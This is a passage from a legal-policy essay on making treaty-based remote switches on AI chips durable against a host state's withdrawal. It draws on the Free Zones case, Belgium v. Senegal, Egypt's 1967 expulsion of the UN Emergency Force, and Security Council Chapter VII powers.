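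In the *Free Zones* case of 1932, the Permanent Court of International Justice accepted that a treaty could create a real right for a state that was not party to it, but warned against presuming this lightly. After Napoleon's defeat, France had to keep customs-free zones on its own territory near Geneva, for Switzerland's benefit. It later claimed that the Treaty of Versailles had abolished them. The Court ruled that Versailles bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, and Switzerland had expressly refused to give up the zones. France, which had moved its customs posts up to the border in 1923, had to withdraw them behind the zones.

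Suppose a host state and the United States agree to keep a switch until 2040 and give Brazil an irrevocable right to insist that the switch stay. If the two parties decide in 2032 to scrap it, they need Brazil's permission. Brazil's right solves a problem with survival clauses, which the parties can normally cancel together. The right adds less when the host state wants to withdraw on its own, because the treaty already binds that state and Brazil would only be another state entitled to complain.

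Brazil's right could matter more if the United States misused the switch. The host state might suspend the treaty because of the American breach, and Brazil could reply that it had done nothing wrong and still held its own right. This argument is untested. The host state would respond that Article 36(2) requires Brazil to comply with the treaty's conditions, so an exit clause or a provision allowing suspension would limit Brazil's right too.

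A different technique could bind a host state that never joins the treaty. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on a duty if the parties intend it to and it expressly accepts in writing. The International Law Commission explained that the outside state cannot revoke the duty without the parties' consent, unless they agreed otherwise. Suppose the United States and China concluded a chip treaty, and a smaller country accepted its switch provisions by letter so that it could buy chips. That letter might look like the informal permission Congo gave Uganda, but it would be much harder to revoke.

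None of these arrangements would bind every state. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted a special rule for treaties that create "objective regimes", which would be valid for all states, and gave the Antarctic Treaty as an example. Others thought a treaty could have such effects only through rights granted to non-parties or through custom. The Commission left the rule out because it doubted that states would accept it.

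### Duties owed to every party

A treaty can make the host state owe its duty to tolerate the switch to all the other parties together. Each of them then has a legal interest in the switch, even if only one operates it. The International Court of Justice recognised duties of this kind in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), when it let Belgium sue Senegal under the Convention against Torture without showing any special injury.

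For chips, this would stop the host state from making a private deal with the switch holder to end the control. If the switch holder agreed to disable the mechanism in return for cheaper minerals, the other parties could object that the two had traded away a protection that belonged to all of them.

A state that promises its consent to a group of states can still withdraw it if the treaty allows. States owe their main duties under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to one another collectively, but any of them may still leave on three months' notice. Revocation does become riskier, because more states can demand compliance, take the matter to court or respond with countermeasures.

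### The UN force that Egypt sent home

An international body may be a safer switch holder than a rival government, because the host state has less reason to fear that it will abuse the switch and more governments would object if the host state expelled it. But the host state can still revoke its consent, as Egypt did in 1967 when it told the United Nations to withdraw its peacekeeping force.

Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt in autumn 1956, after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The UN General Assembly created the UN Emergency Force to supervise a ceasefire and the invaders' withdrawal. The Assembly could not station troops in Egypt without Egypt's consent, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser wanted to keep the right to revoke that consent.

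Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, negotiated a compromise in November. Egypt declared that it would be guided in good faith by its acceptance of the Assembly's resolution when exercising its sovereign rights over the force. The United Nations declared that it was willing to keep the force in Egypt until the force had completed its task. Neither side stated what would happen if they disagreed about whether the task was complete.

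In a private memorandum of August 1957, Hammarskjöld recorded what he thought Egypt had promised. If Egypt asked the force to leave before its task was complete, he would take the matter to the General Assembly. If the Assembly found the work unfinished and Egypt still insisted, Egypt would be breaking its agreement.

On 16 May 1967 an Egyptian general asked the force's commander to withdraw troops from the border with Israel. U Thant, the Burmese diplomat who had succeeded Hammarskjöld, answered that such a request had to come from the government and that he would treat a demand for partial withdrawal as one for complete withdrawal. Two days later the foreign minister formally ended Egypt's consent. U Thant consulted the countries that had supplied troops and complied the same evening, despite what he called serious misgivings. Egypt soon closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and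 war began on 5 June.

Critics argued that U Thant should have gone to the General Assembly first, as Hammarskjöld had planned. Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, compared the force to an umbrella that disappears when it starts to rain. Hammarskjöld's memorandum became public that June and seemed to support the critics.

U Thant replied that the memorandum was a private paper that Egypt had never seen or accepted. He also argued that the 1956 understanding covered only the force's original task of ending the fighting and getting the invaders out. The force had finished that task in early 1957 and had since been patrolling the border under later resolutions. He also thought a peacekeeping force could not stay without the host's consent, and Egyptian soldiers were already moving into the force's positions. India and Yugoslavia, which supplied many of its roughly 3,400 troops, were ready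 to bring their contingents home.

U Thant seems to have had better reasons for withdrawing the force than for withdrawing it so quickly. Even if Egypt had promised to let the force finish its work, the lightly armed peacekeepers had no authority to stay by force. But he could have asked the Assembly to meet while he prepared the withdrawal, and a few days of public debate might have made Egypt reconsider. The good-faith understanding gave Egypt a reason to hesitate and the United Nations possible grounds for complaint, but it did not keep the force in place.

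A body that licensed chips from abroad would avoid this practical weakness, but it could still fail if members left. If several governments each held part of the signing key, the body could be unable to issue licences after only a few withdrew, much as losing the Indian and Yugoslav troops would have crippled the force. The treaty should name replacements for key holders who leave, and define the body's task precisely enough that nobody can declare it complete after a year.

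The UN Security Council is the only international body that could make the host state's consent unnecessary. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can impose binding measures on a state to preserve peace, and the state cannot cancel them by objecting. But the Council often gives way when UN personnel need the host's cooperation. In June 2023, Mali demanded that a UN mission with a Chapter VII mandate leave, and the Council ended the mandate two weeks later. A remote switch would need less cooperation, but the United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions, so the Council could not impose a switch on either of the two largest AI powers against its will.
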